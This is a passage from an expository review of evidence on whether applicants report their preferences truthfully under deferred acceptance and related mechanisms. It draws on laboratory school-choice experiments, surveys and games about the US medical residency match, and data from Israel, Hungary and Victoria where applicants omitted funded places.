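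Getting a good result doesn't prove that a subject understood the mechanism either. Under reversed deferred acceptance, 55% of subjects got their best school, though only 16% sent the best list. Some of those who got their best school, A, had moved B to the top of their list as a precaution. Read from the bottom, their list became D, C, A, B. The computer players had the seats at D and C, so these subjects got A by accident.

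Guillen and Veszteg also asked subjects whether they would reconsider their list if they knew which school each computer player wanted most. This information is useless under all four mechanisms, but 61% said yes, including almost half of those who had submitted the best list. Only 14 of the 209 subjects submitted the best list and gave the theoretically correct answers to this and two similar questions. This is a demanding test, since a person can understand a rule and still be curious about her rivals.

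An earlier experiment by Guillen and Hakimov supports the same conclusion. Under top trading cycles, 85% of subjects were truthful when they knew that the computer players were truthful. When the same subjects had partial information about what the computers would do, many changed their lists, and only 31% were truthful in both cases.

A high truthful rate is therefore weak evidence that people understand a mechanism. This may not matter to a school district, because under deferred acceptance an applicant who reports her real preferences does equally well whether or not she understands why. But someone who is truthful only by default has no reason to stay truthful when a neighbour suggests a strategy, and both good and bad advice easily sway laboratory subjects. Real applicants also have no payment table to copy from, so the default may be weaker outside the laboratory.

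### Parents as subjects

Almost all the subjects in these experiments were students, but it is usually parents who apply to schools. Freer and colleagues recruited 324 parents around Colchester, in the east of England, and 216 students between July 2024 and July 2025. Subjects competed in groups of 18 for 18 seats at seven schools, with parents and students in separate groups. They earned £55 for a seat at their first choice and £40, £30, £20, £10, £5 or £2 for the others, so a parent who got her second choice earned £15 less than if she had got her first. Each subject ranked the schools once and could see how many seats each school had, how many people had higher priority there, and how many others would earn the most there.

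The parents were split evenly between deferred acceptance and two manipulable mechanisms. The students all used deferred acceptance, with half receiving the same payments as the parents and half receiving payments half as large. Under deferred acceptance, 26% of parents reported their preferences truthfully, as did 26% of students with full payments. The rate for students with half payments was 18%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. For the rate of truthful reporting at least, results from experiments on students seem to apply to parents.

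These rates aren't comparable with the much higher 56% to 72% in Michigan, because Chen and Sönmez ignored the order of schools below the district school, while Freer and colleagues required all seven to be in order. Freer and colleagues also mistakenly cite 16% from Guillen and Veszteg as the lowest truthful rate on record for deferred acceptance. That figure is the share of participants who submitted their lists in reverse order in the reversed version, and the truthful rate in the normal version was 68%.

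Freer and colleagues argue that confusion can't explain much of the misreporting, because 88% of the parents and 94% to 98% of the students passed a comprehension quiz within ten minutes. Two thirds of the parents passed at the first attempt. But the control question for deferred acceptance was whether a student who beats another applicant to a school in the first round is certain to keep the place. A parent who correctly answers no knows that places are provisional, but may not know that an honest list is best. The subjects in Tokyo showed how large the gap between those two kinds of knowledge can be.

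Parents did avoid one obvious error more often than students. Four of the 18 subjects in each group were certain of a seat at their best-paying school if they put it first, because the school had more seats than there were people ahead of them. Under deferred acceptance, only 1 of the 24 parents in this position put another school first, compared with 16 of the 48 students. Freer and colleagues take this as a sign that parents misreport more deliberately. The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

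About 80 of the 108 parents misreported their preferences under deferred acceptance, and most of these misreports made no difference. Holding everyone else's list fixed, more than four in five of the misreporting parents got the same school they would have got by reporting truthfully. The other 14 (13% of all parents) got a worse one, on average more than two places further down their true ranking, and nobody got a better one. More than half of the misreporting parents ranked another school above their true favourite. The favourite was often a popular school that would have rejected them anyway.

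Subjects who scored higher on a test of visual reasoning were less likely to submit their true ranking, under every mechanism. If misreporting were mainly a failure to follow the instructions, higher scorers should have been more likely to report truthfully. They may be more inclined to look for a way to gain by misreporting, even when there is none.

### Two mechanisms that give up strategyproofness

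Reporting preferences truthfully under deferred acceptance has a drawback, as an example with three students shows. Each school has one seat. School A's priority order is Ida, Gil, Hal, and school B's is Gil, Hal, Ida.

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gil | A | B | C |
| Hal | A | B | C |
| Ida | B | A | C |

Gil and Hal apply to school A, and Ida applies to school B. A tentatively accepts Gil and rejects Hal. Hal then applies to B and displaces Ida, who applies to A and displaces Gil. Gil applies to B and displaces Hal, who ends up at school C. Ida ends up at A and Gil at B, but each prefers the other's school.

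Hal's application to B kept the other two from their first choices and gained him nothing. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, which the economist Onur Kesten proposed in 2010, cancels such applications. It deletes B from Hal's list, with his consent in the original version, and runs deferred acceptance again. This time Gil keeps A, Ida keeps B, and Hal goes to C as before. The drawback is that Ida now has a seat at B, where Hal has higher priority and which he prefers to C. Economists call this justified envy, and deferred acceptance rules it out when everyone is honest. The education ministry in Flanders accepted this drawback and began trying to introduce the mechanism in 2019.

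The adjustment makes the mechanism manipulable, but misreports that help are hard to find. In the market that Freer and colleagues used, one subject could have moved from her third-best school to her second-best by swapping her first choice with her second and her third with her fourth. A subject would be very unlikely to find this misreport without seeing all the other lists.

The rank-minimizing mechanism ignores priorities altogether. For each possible assignment, it adds up the ranks that applicants gave to the schools they would receive, and it picks an assignment with the smallest total. For Gil, Hal and Ida, deferred acceptance gives a total of 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, and the adjusted assignment gives 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, the lowest possible. An applicant can try to exploit the rule by listing popular schools second and third. That pushes the schools she might otherwise receive further down her list,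 so the total rises more if she doesn't get her first choice.

Freer and colleagues tested both mechanisms on parents, and were the first to try rank minimizing in a laboratory.

| Result for parents | Deferred acceptance | Efficiency-adjusted | Rank-minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted their true ranking | 26% | 29% | 23% |
| Got a better school by misreporting | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| Got a worse school by misreporting | 13% | 27% | 41% |
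| Average position of school received, if all were honest | 2.72 | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| Average position of school received, with the actual lists | 2.84 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Had justified envy | 14% | 29% | 51% |

Parents were about equally honest under the three mechanisms, so strategyproofness had no measurable effect on honesty, but it did reduce the harm from misreporting. Misreports left the average parent 0.12 of a position worse off under deferred acceptance, 0.30 under the efficiency-adjusted version and almost 0.7 under rank minimizing. Even with these misreports, rank minimizing gave parents better schools on average than deferred acceptance did. A district that cared only about average satisfaction could reasonably choose it, if it was willing to explain to half of its families why someone with lower priority had a place they wanted.

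The efficiency-adjusted mechanism performed worst. Its gain over deferred acceptance was too small to distinguish from zero, and twice as many parents had justified envy. Subjects with higher reasoning scores also seemed to get worse schools under it, perhaps because they tried harder to manipulate it. This pattern is not statistically clear when reasoning is measured with a longer version of the test.

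### Can a manipulable mechanism produce more honesty?

An earlier experiment was much more favorable to efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. *School Choice with Consent* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Kesten, 2022) found that 67% of reports were truthful under it, compared with 44% under ordinary deferred acceptance, even though only the latter is strategyproof.

The 500 subjects, mostly students from Bonn, took part online. They competed in groups of five for one seat at each of five schools and could see everyone's payments and priorities. They kept the same preferences for all 20 rounds but faced changing opponents, and nobody advised them to be truthful. Some could consent to waive a priority that did not benefit them, some had to object to keep it, and for others the waiver was automatic. The truthful rates in these three versions were 71%, 68% and 62%, respectively.

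Cerrone and colleagues suggest that the adjusted mechanism may be so complicated that subjects see no way to game it and report truthfully by default. Guillen and Veszteg identified the same default behaviour, and if it is the reason, the extra honesty is little evidence that subjects understood the mechanism. Cerrone and colleagues also noticed that the subjects who gained most from the adjustment were the most truthful, so some may have trusted the mechanism because they did well under it. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

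Freer and colleagues found 29% against 26%. With 108 parents under each mechanism, this 3-point gap is compatible with a true difference anywhere from about 9 points in favour of ordinary deferred acceptance to about 15 points in favour of the adjusted mechanism. They could therefore have missed a modest advantage for the adjusted mechanism, but probably not one of 23 points.

Several differences between the designs can be set aside. Freer and colleagues made the waiver automatic, but in Bonn honesty was still 18 points higher under the automatic version than under deferred acceptance. Repetition doesn't explain the high rates in Bonn either, because honesty there was highest before subjects had any experience, then dropped sharply in the first few rounds and levelled off. Freer and colleagues describe the Bonn rates as flat over time, which overlooks the early drop. The choice of subjects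 is also an unlikely cause, since parents and students in Colchester were equally honest under deferred acceptance. However, no students there tried the adjusted mechanism.

The remaining possible explanations are the subjects' information, the size of the market and the way the experimenters explained the rules. Subjects in Bonn saw the full tables, so under deferred acceptance they could often work out that a school was out of reach and rank it lower without hurting their outcome. This would lower the truthful rate even if nobody was confused. The same calculation is much harder under the adjusted mechanism, and in Colchester nobody had enough information to do it under either mechanism. Freer and colleagues also taught a simpler version of the adjustment, in which the computer finalizes the assignments at schools that rejected nobody and then starts again with the rest. If complexity discourages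 people from strategizing, a simpler explanation would weaken the effect. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time, so the advantage found in Bonn may be real but confined to markets like that one.

The two experiments differ even more in efficiency. An assignment is Pareto-efficient if no change could give someone a better school without giving someone else a worse one. With automatic waivers, the adjusted mechanism produced an efficient assignment in 80% of cases in Bonn and about 3% in Colchester. Freer and colleagues attribute most of the gap to honesty. They tested this by simulating their own market at 70% honesty, which raised the efficient share to 33%. But Bonn reached 80% with only 62% of reports truthful, so honesty can't be the whole explanation. A market with 18 people offers many more possible swaps than one with five, and a single missed swap makes the assignment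 inefficient.

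## The United States medical residency match

If any group of applicants reports truthfully under deferred acceptance, it should be American medical students. The mechanism determines where they will spend years of hospital training, known as a residency, and they get plenty of advice beforehand. Subjects in school choice experiments, by contrast, usually learn it in a few minutes and play for small sums.

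The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP) runs the match every March. In 2026, 48,050 applicants submitted rank-order lists for 44,344 positions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Match Day 2026* (2026).

### Which side proposes

The NRMP adopted a form of deferred acceptance in the early 1950s, a decade before Gale and Shapley described it. In the original version, training programmes proposed to applicants. Deferred acceptance is strategyproof only for the side that proposes, so an applicant could sometimes gain by misreporting.

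Suppose two programmes, City and Lakeside, have one position each. Jan prefers City and Kim prefers Lakeside, but City prefers Kim and Lakeside prefers Jan. When programmes propose, City proposes to Kim and Lakeside proposes to Jan. Neither applicant has a better offer, so both end up at their second choice. If Jan leaves Lakeside off her list, she turns its offer down. Lakeside then proposes to Kim, who gives up City for it, and City proposes to Jan. She gets her first choice by pretending that she would rather go unmatched than train at Lakeside. When applicants propose, both get their first choice immediately, so Jan gets City by being honest.

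By the mid-1990s, medical students' groups were complaining that the procedure favoured hospitals and that applicants could game it. The NRMP asked the economist Alvin Roth to help redesign it, and since 1998 the applicants have proposed. The new procedure also handles special cases, such as couples who want positions near each other, so it isn't strictly strategyproof. But Rees-Jones (2016), in *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, cites simulations in which between zero and nine applicants a year, out of 20,000 to 25,000, could have gained from a misreport.

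### Decisions that come before the list

An applicant applies to programmes, some of them invite her to an interview, and she then ranks the ones where she interviewed. In the NRMP's 2025 survey, the median student from an MD-granting school who matched in her preferred specialty sent 32 applications, received 15 invitations, attended 14 interviews and ranked 13 programmes (Murphy 2026, *Which factors do applicants weigh most when picking residency programs?*).

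Strategyproofness doesn't help her choose those 32. In at least 20 specialties, applicants can also signal interest to a limited number of programmes (Murphy, 2025). Signalling a programme that would never invite her wastes the signal, much as an unrealistic first choice is wasted under the Boston mechanism. A student can therefore rank 13 programmes in her true order of preference, and a study of her list would count her as truthful, even though her favourite programme isn't on it.

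Programmes can also use interviews to pressure applicants. The NRMP forbids programmes to offer applicants a high rank in exchange for being ranked highly themselves, but 16 of the students Rees-Jones surveyed (3%) said they had received such an offer. Only three of the 16 said they had misreported their preferences. Fees for ranking more programmes probably matter even less. When Rees-Jones wrote, applicants could rank up to 700 programmes and paid extra only beyond 20, and most rank fewer than that.

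The NRMP told applicants on its website that honesty was their best strategy, offered tutorials on the algorithm and mentioned that research on it had contributed to a Nobel Prize. Other explanations are less precise. Murphy, writing for the American Medical Association, says students should rank by preference because the algorithm processes their preferences before those of the programmes. That reason is not sufficient, because the Boston mechanism also starts from the applicants' lists, and applicants who followed the same advice there could lose a place.

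### What students said about their lists

In 2012, Rees-Jones and three colleagues approached nearly all of the 122 fully accredited medical schools in the United States, and 23 agreed to forward a survey. Students answered after submitting their lists but before learning their results, so knowing where they were going couldn't change how they remembered their preferences. The survey asked whether their lists matched the exact order of their true preferences. Of the 558 who answered, 83% said yes. Thirty (5%) said they had chosen their list strategically, two said they had made a mistake, and 61 (11%) gave another reason.

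Of the 27 strategic students who gave a usable true order for their top four programmes, 15 had submitted a list that ranked another programme above their favourite.

Rees-Jones proves a limit on how much such a misreport can harm a student. Suppose her true list would place her at programme X and her false list places her at a different programme, Y. She must prefer X, because reporting truthfully never gives her a worse match. But a student whose real preferences matched the false list would also do best by reporting truthfully, so Y must rank above X on that list. A misreport can therefore harm her only by placing her at the less preferred of two programmes whose order she reversed. Five of the 27 had swapped only their third and fourth choices, so at worst they would train at their fourth choice instead of their third.

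Students with better grades and test scores were less likely to say they had been strategic. An increase of one standard deviation in academic ability was associated with a drop of 2 percentage points, which is large relative to the overall rate of 5%. When 129 students took the survey again a week or two later, only five changed their answer about whether they had been truthful. As with other self-reports, 5% is probably an undercount.

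### Checking the answers against expected well-being

Rees-Jones examined whether students who said they had misreported submitted different kinds of lists. The survey asked students to rate each of their top four programmes from 1 to 100 on how good their life would be there, how satisfied they would be and how happy they would feel on a typical day. They also rated nine other features, including prestige, location, stress and how desirable the programme was for a partner. Students who rank by preference should tend to place programmes they rate higher nearer the top of their lists, and misreporting should weaken the link between ratings and rankings.

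The table gives the estimated chance that a student ranks one programme above another when she rates it one standard deviation higher. If ratings were unrelated to rankings, every figure would be 50%.

| Rating | Said list was truthful | Strategic | Other reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life overall | 80% | 67% | 62% |
| Life satisfaction | 76% | 72% | 68% |
| Happiness on a typical day | 69% | 65% | 59% |
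| Index of the nine other features | 91% | 81% | 84% |

For the strategic students, the gaps in satisfaction and happiness are small enough to be due to chance. The other gaps are not, so careless clicking probably doesn't explain the 17%. It is less clear that everyone in the 17% misreported, especially the 61 with other reasons.

Those 61 students often wrote about a partner, their family or where they needed to live. For example, a student might like a programme in Seattle best but rank one in Chicago first because her husband works there. She misreported if "preferences" means what she wants from a training programme, but economists use the word to mean where she would choose to go, all things considered. In that sense she told the truth, and the match should send her to Chicago. Rees-Jones suspects that many of these students had the first sense in mind, and mostly relies on the 5% who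 said they were strategic.

The pattern of answers supports him. Of the 36 students who applied as part of a couple, 25% gave "another reason" as their explanation, compared with 10% of the rest. Couples rank pairs of programmes, so asking about one partner's true order hardly makes sense. The share was 17% among students in long-term relationships, 7% among single students and 9% among married ones. Perhaps married students already count a spouse's needs as part of what they want.

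The well-being check can't show which sense a student had in mind. A student who moves to Chicago for her husband may expect to be less happy there herself, so her list will fit her happiness ratings badly even though it reflects where she wants to go. The index includes the partner's view, but it assumes that all students in relationships give that view the same weight. A student who gives it much more weight will look as if she misreported.

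### The match organisation's surveys

The NRMP asks applicants which ranking strategies they used and lets them choose several. In NRMP (2019), 4% of final-year students at US schools said they had ranked programmes by their likelihood of matching, as did 10% of independent applicants, a group that includes graduates of foreign schools. The corresponding figures in NRMP (2017) were 4% and 12%. The 4% is close to the share of students who told Rees-Jones they had been strategic.

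The newest edition, NRMP's *Charting Outcomes* (2025), had 14,820 responses, from 31% of the applicants who received it. Murphy reports that 95% of final-year students at MD schools and 93% of those at DO schools, which teach osteopathic medicine, said they had ranked programmes in order of preference. More than 40% of the MD students had also ranked less competitive programmes as a "safety net". This is a misreport only if they ranked those programmes above ones they preferred. Under deferred acceptance, adding a safe option at the bottom of a list does not reduce an applicant's chances at the programmes above it.

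Rees-Jones surveyed students only at MD schools, whose final-year students made up 43% of the applicants the NRMP contacted in 2025. Independent applicants were more than twice as likely as those final-year students to say they ranked programs by their chances of matching, so strategic misreporting is probably more common across the whole match than in his survey.

*Misunderstanding the Match* (Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues, 2020) reports a smaller survey, answered by 140 third-year students at one midwestern school. Of these, 63% said their perceived competitiveness would influence their list at least moderately. The survey also asked what students would do if they learned how a programme had ranked them, which shouldn't affect a list of true preferences. Of the 135 who answered, 23% said they would move a programme down if it had ranked them low, and 6% said they would move one up if it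 had ranked them at the top.

These students were answering hypothetical questions a year before their own match, and some may have had a good reason to change their lists. A student who learns that a programme wants her may expect better mentoring there, and so prefer it. Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2021) accept in *Response to "Misunderstanding the Match"* that adjusting a list after a programme shows strong interest isn't necessarily irrational, though they advise against more than minor changes. But this explanation fits the 6% who reacted to good news better than the 23% who reacted to bad news. We would expect more students to react to bad news if they were trying not to waste a high rank on a programme that would reject them. A programme's lack of interest may also upset students more than its interest pleases them.

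### A second match for money

*An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match* (Rees-Jones and Skowronek, 2018) avoided the problem of unknown preferences by putting students through a second match. Shortly after the 2017 deadline for the real preference lists, 25 medical schools forwarded an invitation to their students, and 1,714 took part before the real results came out.

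Each student competed with 49 simulated applicants for places at five invented residencies, with ten places each. Students received a gift card worth $50, $25, $15, $10 or $7.50, depending on the residency they matched with, or $5 if they went unmatched. The simulated applicants all preferred the residencies in that order, from the $50 one down. The residencies preferred applicants with high test scores, which the experimenters assigned at random, but other factors also counted, so every applicant had some chance at every residency. The experimenters told students that the NRMP's standard algorithm would determine the matches and gave them a link to the NRMP's training materials.

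The best list ranked the residencies by payment, but 399 students (23%) submitted a different one. Most of them ranked all five residencies in the wrong order. About 28% of the 399 left residencies off but kept the rest in order, and 7% left some off and put the rest in the wrong order. Some of the short lists may reflect indifference more than confusion, since a student who dropped only the last residency risked at most $2.50. Students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others, but part of that gap arose because students with low assigned scores misreported more often.

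The table shows how much the share of truthful lists changed with each factor, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Factor | On its own | Other factors held equal |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned test score, one standard deviation higher | +4 | About the same |
| Score on a reasoning test, one standard deviation higher | +3 | About the same |
| Overestimated own rank on the reasoning test | +2* | +8 |
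| Had advice from the NRMP website | +12 | +10 |
| Had advice from medical school | +8 | +4* |
| Had advice from other students | +4 | −1* |
| Trusted residencies to rank students by quality | −5 | About the same |
| Trusted other students to be truthful | 0* | About the same |

The assigned score was the only one of these factors that was random, so only its effect is clearly causal. In the second-lowest tenth of scores, 29% of students misreported, compared with 14% in the second-highest tenth. A student who thinks she is a weak candidate may try to make up for it by being cautious. Overconfident students were more truthful, perhaps because they saw less need for caution.

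The result for advice is encouraging but hard to interpret. Students who consult the NRMP's website may already be more careful, and a substantial part of the advice students described, from every source, was wrong. Trust in the NRMP explained little, because 97% of students trusted it to run the algorithm honestly.

Rees-Jones and Skowronek also tested whether students misreport to protect themselves from disappointment. They asked a random half of the students where they expected to match and reminded them of their answer as they ranked. The reminder made no measurable difference.

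### From the game back to the match

Of the students who said they had misreported to the NRMP, 33% misreported in the game, compared with 23% of the others. Students who shortened their lists in the game also tended to submit shorter lists in the real match. Behavior in the game therefore partly reflects how students approached the match, but it poorly predicts what any one student did. The percentages imply that only about 7% of participants said they had misreported to the NRMP, and that about nine in ten of those who misreported in the game said they had been truthful in the match.

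Some of them may have misreported in both the match and the game, without admitting to the researchers or themselves that they had done so in the match. Others probably made a mistake in the game that they had avoided in the match. The game took minutes and offered at most $50, while a student can discuss her real list with advisers for weeks. The game also showed participants the average test score of the students each residency admitted, which may have tempted them to aim for the residency that matched their own score.

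The game made honesty easier in one respect, because a student could submit the best list by copying the payment table, as in Guillen and Veszteg's experiment. Some of the 77% who were truthful may therefore not have understood the mechanism either. The 23% who misreported in the game are better evidence that many students misunderstand the match than of how many misreported in it. Among MD students, the share who misreport strategically in the real match is probably between the 5% who admitted it and this 23%.

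## Applicants who turned down free funding in Israel, Hungary and Australia

The estimates for the American residency match are so uncertain because researchers can't observe which programmes students really prefer. Graduate psychology programmes in Israel, Hungarian colleges and colleges in the Australian state of Victoria let applicants list the same place twice, once with funding and once without. Almost anyone who wants the place should prefer it with funding, so researchers can identify likely misreports without knowing which programmes applicants prefer.

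Listing a programme both with and without funding lets applicants show how much the money matters to them. Someone might want programme A if it comes with a scholarship but otherwise prefer programme B. She can list A with funding, then B, then A without funding, and deferred acceptance treats these as three separate options. Whether or not she prefers A to B, she can lose the scholarship through either kind of obvious misrepresentation. She won't be considered for it if she leaves the funded version of A off her list, or if she ranks it below the unfunded version and gets the unfunded one.

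### Israel: one relevant list in five

Until 2014, Israeli psychology departments admitted graduate students in three rounds of phone calls, and applicants had to decide whether to accept an offer or hold out for a better one. The departments then switched to deferred acceptance, which let applicants submit ranked lists of any length. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-Proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, two of whom had proposed the new system, studied the lists from its first two years.

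In all their emails and letters, the matching system and the departments advised applicants to submit their true preferences and told them that a false list could only hurt them. The website repeated this advice in several forms, and anyone who asked how the procedure worked got a careful explanation and a link to a lecture. The stakes were substantial, since scholarships for a master's degree paid between about $2,000 and $23,000 a year.

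In 2014 and 2015, applicants submitted 704 lists that included an unfunded position in a programme that also offered funded ones. Of these, 137 (19.5%) contained an obvious misrepresentation. Applicants left the funded version off 68 lists and ranked it below the unfunded one on 73 (both occurred on four lists). The 137 lists were about 7% of all lists submitted in those years.

### Why someone might refuse a scholarship

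These lists are misreports only if applicants preferred to have the funding. An applicant might turn it down because it carries a stigma or comes with obligations, or might have filled in the form wrongly.

Stigma is unlikely to explain why applicants in Israel turned down funding, because the money was presented as an excellence award with names such as "Dean's Scholarship". Applicants also knew that their lists were secret. A programme could learn that an applicant had ranked the funded version only if it admitted her to that version. The scholarships came with no conditions.

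Hassidim and colleagues also tested a weaker assumption, that an applicant who dislikes funding dislikes it at every programme. Of the 289 lists that included at least two programmes with both funded and unfunded versions, 55 contained an obvious misrepresentation. In 24 of these, the applicant had ranked the funded version above the unfunded one at one programme but not at another. A general dislike of funding can't explain those 24 lists, which are 8.3% of the 289. It could explain the other 31, though it is hard to think why an applicant would have such a dislike.

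Mistakes in filling out the form are harder to rule out, but there is evidence against them. A pop-up message warned applicants who ranked only one version of a programme. Nobody complained afterwards about entering a list wrongly, and fewer than 4% of the applicants with an obvious misrepresentation recalled any technical problem. When researchers later asked applicants why they had misrepresented their preferences, the most common answers were that they had little chance of funding and that they were trying to improve their chances of admission.

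### Weaker applicants and unreliable memories

About 15% of the applicants in the study were so weak that no programme ranked them. They were more than twice as likely as the others to submit an obvious misrepresentation. They may understand the mechanism less well, or they may take less care over options they don't expect to get. The admissions data can't distinguish between these explanations.

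An experiment by the economist Shengwu Li assigned priority at random, which separates its effect from that of ability. Groups of four students ranked cash prizes of up to $1.25 under a serial dictatorship, after learning a number from 1 to 10 that determined their place in the order. Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that subjects with the lowest priority number were about 37 percentage points more likely to put the prizes in the wrong order than those with the highest. Low priority therefore causes misreports even when ability stays the same, as it also did in Rees-Jones and Skowronek's game with medical students.

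In the Israeli match, researchers could also compare what applicants said about their lists with what they had submitted. They telephoned applicants after the 2015 results and reached 292 of the 444 whose lists could have contained an obvious misrepresentation. Of the 53 respondents who had submitted one, only 29 admitted it, while 12 of the 230 others wrongly said they had. Their answers alone would have given a rate of 14%, but the true rate among these respondents was 19%. This supports treating the 5% from Rees-Jones's survey as an undercount.

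Fifty-nine respondents said they had ranked some programme higher or lower than they truly preferred it, and 41 of these had not submitted an obvious misrepresentation. Together with the 53 who had, they bring the share of respondents with some sign of misreporting to about a third, although some of the 41 may have misremembered. *The Limits of Incentives in Economic Matching Procedures* (2020), the published version of the study, concludes that other kinds of misreporting were common.

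Few of the obvious misrepresentations lost the applicant a scholarship. Hassidim and colleagues corrected one list at a time and reran the match, counting anyone who had applied in both years only once. Of the 130 applicants, 3 gained funding when the funded version was moved directly above the unfunded one, and 10 did when it was moved to the top of the list. Each of these applicants had lost at least $2,050 a year.

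### Hungary: the same choice on a national scale

About 100,000 people apply to Hungarian bachelor's programmes each year through a version of deferred acceptance. Most applicants are eligible for a tuition waiver, which programmes award by academic score, and they can list each programme with and without it. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2023), in *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that 11% of applicants gave up a free chance of a waiver. In 12.3% to 18.7% of these cases, the applicant would have received a waiver if she had asked for it properly. The average loss was $6,600, compared with a 2013 minimum wage of about $4,000 a year.

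The Hungarian mechanism isn't fully strategyproof, because applicants pay about $7 for each programme after the third and, since 2012, can list only five. But the fee and the limit apply to programmes, so adding the funded version of a programme already on the list costs nothing and doesn't count towards the limit. Some applicants may not have known this, so Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, looked at people who had entered both versions of at least one programme without paying extra, and so must have seen how the fee worked. Almost 8% of them still made an obvious misrepresentation elsewhere on their list.

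This draft covers about 525,000 applicants' lists from 2009 to 2014. The mistake can show only in lists that include an unfunded place. These made up 41% of the total, and 27% of them contained an obvious misrepresentation. In more than nine out of ten of those cases, the applicant had left the funded version off the list rather than ranking it too low.

Some of these people may not have made a mistake. The state pays for at most 12 semesters, and an older applicant who had used them up without declaring it would appear to be refusing a waiver. Another might be saving her remaining semesters for an expensive master's degree. Shorrer and Sóvágó therefore also give figures for applicants straight from school. Of these, 5.8% made an obvious misrepresentation, or 17% of those who listed an unfunded place, and 4% to 9% of the misrepresentations were consequential. These figures are more reliable,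 but they leave out many older and academically weaker applicants who were eligible and may be more prone to mistakes.

### After the government cut the waivers

In December 2011, the Hungarian government announced a cut in waivers for 2012, concentrated in three fields. The number fell from 4,900 to 250 in business and economics, from 1,300 to 300 in law and from 2,100 to 1,000 in the social sciences. The other fields together lost 7%. In 2013, the government restored waivers to the programmes that had lost them completely, but they remained scarce.

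Under a strategyproof rule, applicants have no reason to drop the funded version after such a change, since a small chance of free tuition is better than none. Yet the share of school leavers' applications with an obvious misrepresentation rose from 5.5% in 2011 to 24.7% in 2013 in the three affected fields, compared with a rise from 1.8% to 2.6% in the other fields.

Part of the increase could come from a change in who applied. People who could afford only a funded place may have switched to other fields, and they never made this mistake because they didn't list unfunded places. Applications to the affected fields fell by about a third. Shorrer and Sóvágó calculated the worst case, in which every application that disappeared would have been free of obvious misrepresentation. The cut would then have raised the rate by 9.7 percentage points, which is about half of the main estimate but still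 a large effect.

A second complication is that the government attached conditions to the waivers in 2012. Students who took one had to work in Hungary for as many years as they had studied, within 20 years of graduating, or repay the money with interest. Those who planned to emigrate might have preferred to pay, although they could also have accepted the place and then declined the waiver. If this obligation explained the increase, the increase should have been largest among medical students, because Hungarian doctors often emigrate, and small among law students, whose training is little use abroad. But the rate rose by 17 points in law and did not rise in medicine, where the government had not cut the waivers.

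Before the reform, from 2009 to 2011, a given applicant was also more likely to leave out the waiver at programmes where it was harder to get. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2024), in *Dominated choices under deferred acceptance mechanism*, conclude from both kinds of evidence that making waivers more selective causes more dominated choices. Most of the additional misreports after the cut were probably harmless. In the 2018 draft, they found that the reform reduced the number of consequential misreports in the affected fields in 2013 and hardly changed it in 2014, because fewer applicants could have won a waiver, however they filled in the form.

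### Who gets the unclaimed waivers

When an applicant fails to claim a waiver, it goes to someone else. Shorrer and Sóvágó looked at 2,013 applicants who were paying for a place they could have had free, and asked who would lose out if they had all listed the funded version. They found that 663 people had a college place only because of someone else's mistake, and another 1,350 had received an option they ranked higher than the one they would otherwise have got.

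An unclaimed waiver can increase the number of students because many programmes run out of waivers before seats. Suppose one applicant would attend with or without a waiver and another can't afford to attend without one. If the first forgets to ask for the waiver, the second can receive it and both can enrol. As a rough indication of how many more students could be placed, *The Large Core of College Admission Markets* (2025) reports that Hungary could place 1.9% more applicants if it stopped awarding funding by merit, and the assignment would still be stable.

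The people who gained from these mistakes lived in slightly poorer areas than the people who made them, with average incomes of about $6,560 a year compared with $6,890. Better-off applicants were also more likely to make an obvious misrepresentation, perhaps because the money mattered less to them. A campaign that persuaded every Hungarian applicant to list the funded version would protect individuals from an expensive error, but it would also shift some funding towards richer families and leave fewer people with a college place.

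### Australia: many omissions, few losses

In 2007, a student in Victoria could apply for many college courses either at the full fee, about 17,000 Australian dollars a year, or at a subsidised fee with a median of about 7,000. The courses were otherwise identical. Artemov, Che and He (2017), in *Strategic 'Mistakes'*, studied school leavers who applied through the state's central admissions office.

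In Australia, an applicant could receive one full-fee offer and one subsidised offer, so the order in which she listed the two versions of a course made no difference. Only leaving out the subsidised version counts as an obvious misrepresentation. Applicants could list at most 12 courses, and someone with a full list might have had to leave out a course she wanted, so Artemov and colleagues kept only the 27,922 applicants with shorter lists. Of these, 2,915 had listed a full-fee course that also came in a subsidised version, and 1,009 had left out the subsidised version at least once. That is 35% of the 2,915 and 3.6% of the 27,922.

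Adding the missing course would have changed the result for between 14 and 201 of the 1,009 applicants who made the mistake, so at least 80% of them lost nothing by it. The number is 14 if they would all have ranked the course below every other subsidised course on their lists, and 201 if they would all have ranked it first.

These applicants seem to have left out places they didn't expect to get. Those with lower admission scores omitted more subsidised courses, even compared with people who had done equally well on a separate test of general ability. Artemov and colleagues didn't find that the courses at the top of applicants' lists were unusually easy to enter compared with those at the bottom, as they should have been if applicants had tried to game the system by moving easier courses up.

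Applicants in Victoria, Australia, submitted a preliminary list before they knew their scores and could revise it afterwards. On average, the revised lists contained more omissions of subsidised courses but fewer that affected the outcome. Applicants seem to have used their scores to work out which courses they could safely leave out. If they had only been learning how the mechanism worked, both numbers should have fallen.

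### The three studies side by side

| | Israel, 2014–15 | Hungary, 2009–14 | Victoria, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with an obvious misrepresentation | 137 | About 58,000 | 1,009 |
| Rate among lists that could have contained one | 19.5% of 704 | 27% of about 214,000 | 35% of 2,915 |
| Rate among all lists studied | 7% of 1,934 | 11% of about 525,000 | 3.6% of 27,922 |
| Share payoff-relevant | 2–8% | 12.3–18.7% | 1.4–20% |
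| Average cost when payoff-relevant | No average, but at least $2,050 a year | $6,600 | No estimate, but the usual fee gap was about $7,500 a year |

The ranking of the countries depends on the denominator. Victoria has the highest rate among applicants who could have made the mistake but the lowest among all applicants, because few Victorians listed a full-fee course. Its rate by the first measure would be even higher if ranking the subsidised version too low also counted as a mistake there.

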